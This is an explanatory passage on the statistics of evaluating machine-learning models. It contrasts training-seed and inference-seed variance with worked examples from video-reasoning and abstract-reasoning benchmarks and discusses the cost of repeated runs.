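On the *CLEVR*-based questions, their method beat the best baseline without annotations by 1.1 ± 0.5 points on the ID test and by 4.7 ± 1.4 points on the OOD test. Both gains are clear, but the size of the OOD gain is much less certain. The intervals for the method's own accuracy were ±0.56 points on the ID test and ±1.11 on the OOD test. Sampling error alone would give about ±0.6 for the 21,000 ID questions and ±0.7 for the 22,000 OOD questions. Differences between training runs therefore seem to add little uncertainty to the ID score but a good deal to the OOD score.

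The bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. If none of three runs failed, none of the 10,000 resampled tables will contain a failure either, and the interval will be too narrow.

### Training seeds and inference seeds

A model that writes out its reasoning usually picks each word partly at random, so the same trained model can score differently each time it is tested. The inference seed fixes these random choices. Papers sometimes use several inference seeds to show that a result is robust, but this doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again.

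Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Fix, Reason*, give an example. In their method, a larger model points a smaller one to the parts of a video that it overlooked. This raised the smaller model's average over eight video benchmarks from 47.8% to 56.5%. They then tested the trained model with three inference seeds:

| Inference seed | LVBench | MVBench | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
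| 42 | 38.1% | 68.8% | 56.5% |
| 123 | 39.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| 456 | 36.4% | 68.7% | 56.2% |
| Published spread (points) | ±1.3 | ±0.1 | ±0.4 |

The published ±0.4 is the mean of the eight benchmarks' standard deviations. The three overall averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 points, depending on the formula. Either way, random choices in the answers can't explain a gain of almost nine points.

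But all three rows come from one training run, so they don't show what a second training run would have scored. This matters most for the smaller differences in the paper. Huang and colleagues tried five strengths of a penalty for relying on the larger model's hints and report one average score for each, from weakest to strongest: 54.4%, 56.5%, 53.5%, 53.4% and 54.0%. The inference seeds can't show whether the second setting is really the best or its training run was lucky by two points.

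Suppose that training seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$ and inference seeds one of $\sigma_I$. With $n$ training runs and $k$ inference seeds for each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{nk}.$$

Increasing $k$ reduces only the second term. If $\sigma_T$ were 2 points and $\sigma_I$ were 0.4, three inference seeds on one trained model would give a standard error of 2.0 points, while three trained models with one inference seed each would give 1.2.

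Inference seeds are still the only seeds outsiders can vary when they test a finished commercial model, and an average over them can also hide whether the model fails on the same questions each time. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly on a single try. Its expected accuracy is the mean of the $p_i$, but the share of questions it gets right on all of $k$ tries is the mean of $p_i^k$. If a model has a 97% chance on every question, its average accuracy is 97%, but it gets only 89% of the questions right on all four of four tries. A model that always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and never the rest has the same average accuracy, but its share right on all four tries is also 97%.

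*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses "sampling stability" for consistency over repeated runs of the same prompt, and "perturbation stability" for consistency across prompts that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details. A model that always fails on a reworded question has a different weakness from one that sometimes fails on the original. Running the original question with more inference seeds would reveal only the second weakness.

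### The cost of more runs

Repeating the training often takes substantial computing resources. Huang and colleagues trained on eight A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each and needed the larger model's help throughout. Another training seed would require all of this again, while another inference seed requires only another pass through the benchmarks. It is understandable that papers on large models often repeat only inference, but they should then say that their results come from a single training run.

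For small networks, the compute needed depends mainly on the number of comparisons. Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested 14 models on I-RAVEN, on a variant of it with added lines, and on the ten A-I-RAVEN regimes. Training each model with three seeds in each of these 12 settings took 504 runs, and ten seeds would have taken 1,680.

Only nine of the 168 entries have a standard deviation above 10 points, so adding seven runs to each of these would take 63 runs, instead of the 1,176 needed to do the same for every entry. This would show whether entries like PrAE's 43.0% come from one bad run. It would not catch failures in the other entries that the first three seeds happened to miss, so it also makes sense to add runs for the comparisons that matter most to the paper's conclusions, such as a new method and its closest rival.

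McCoy and colleagues repeated only the last stage of training to make 100 runs practical, so they couldn't measure the effect of different pretraining runs. They suspect the variation would have been even larger if they had repeated pretraining too.

A developer who wants to use one particular trained model needs to run the OOD test on that model, without training many others, because an average over other seeds may not apply to it. If the developer trains ten models and keeps the one with the best OOD score, that score is partly luck, and a fair estimate requires OOD items that weren't used to choose the model.
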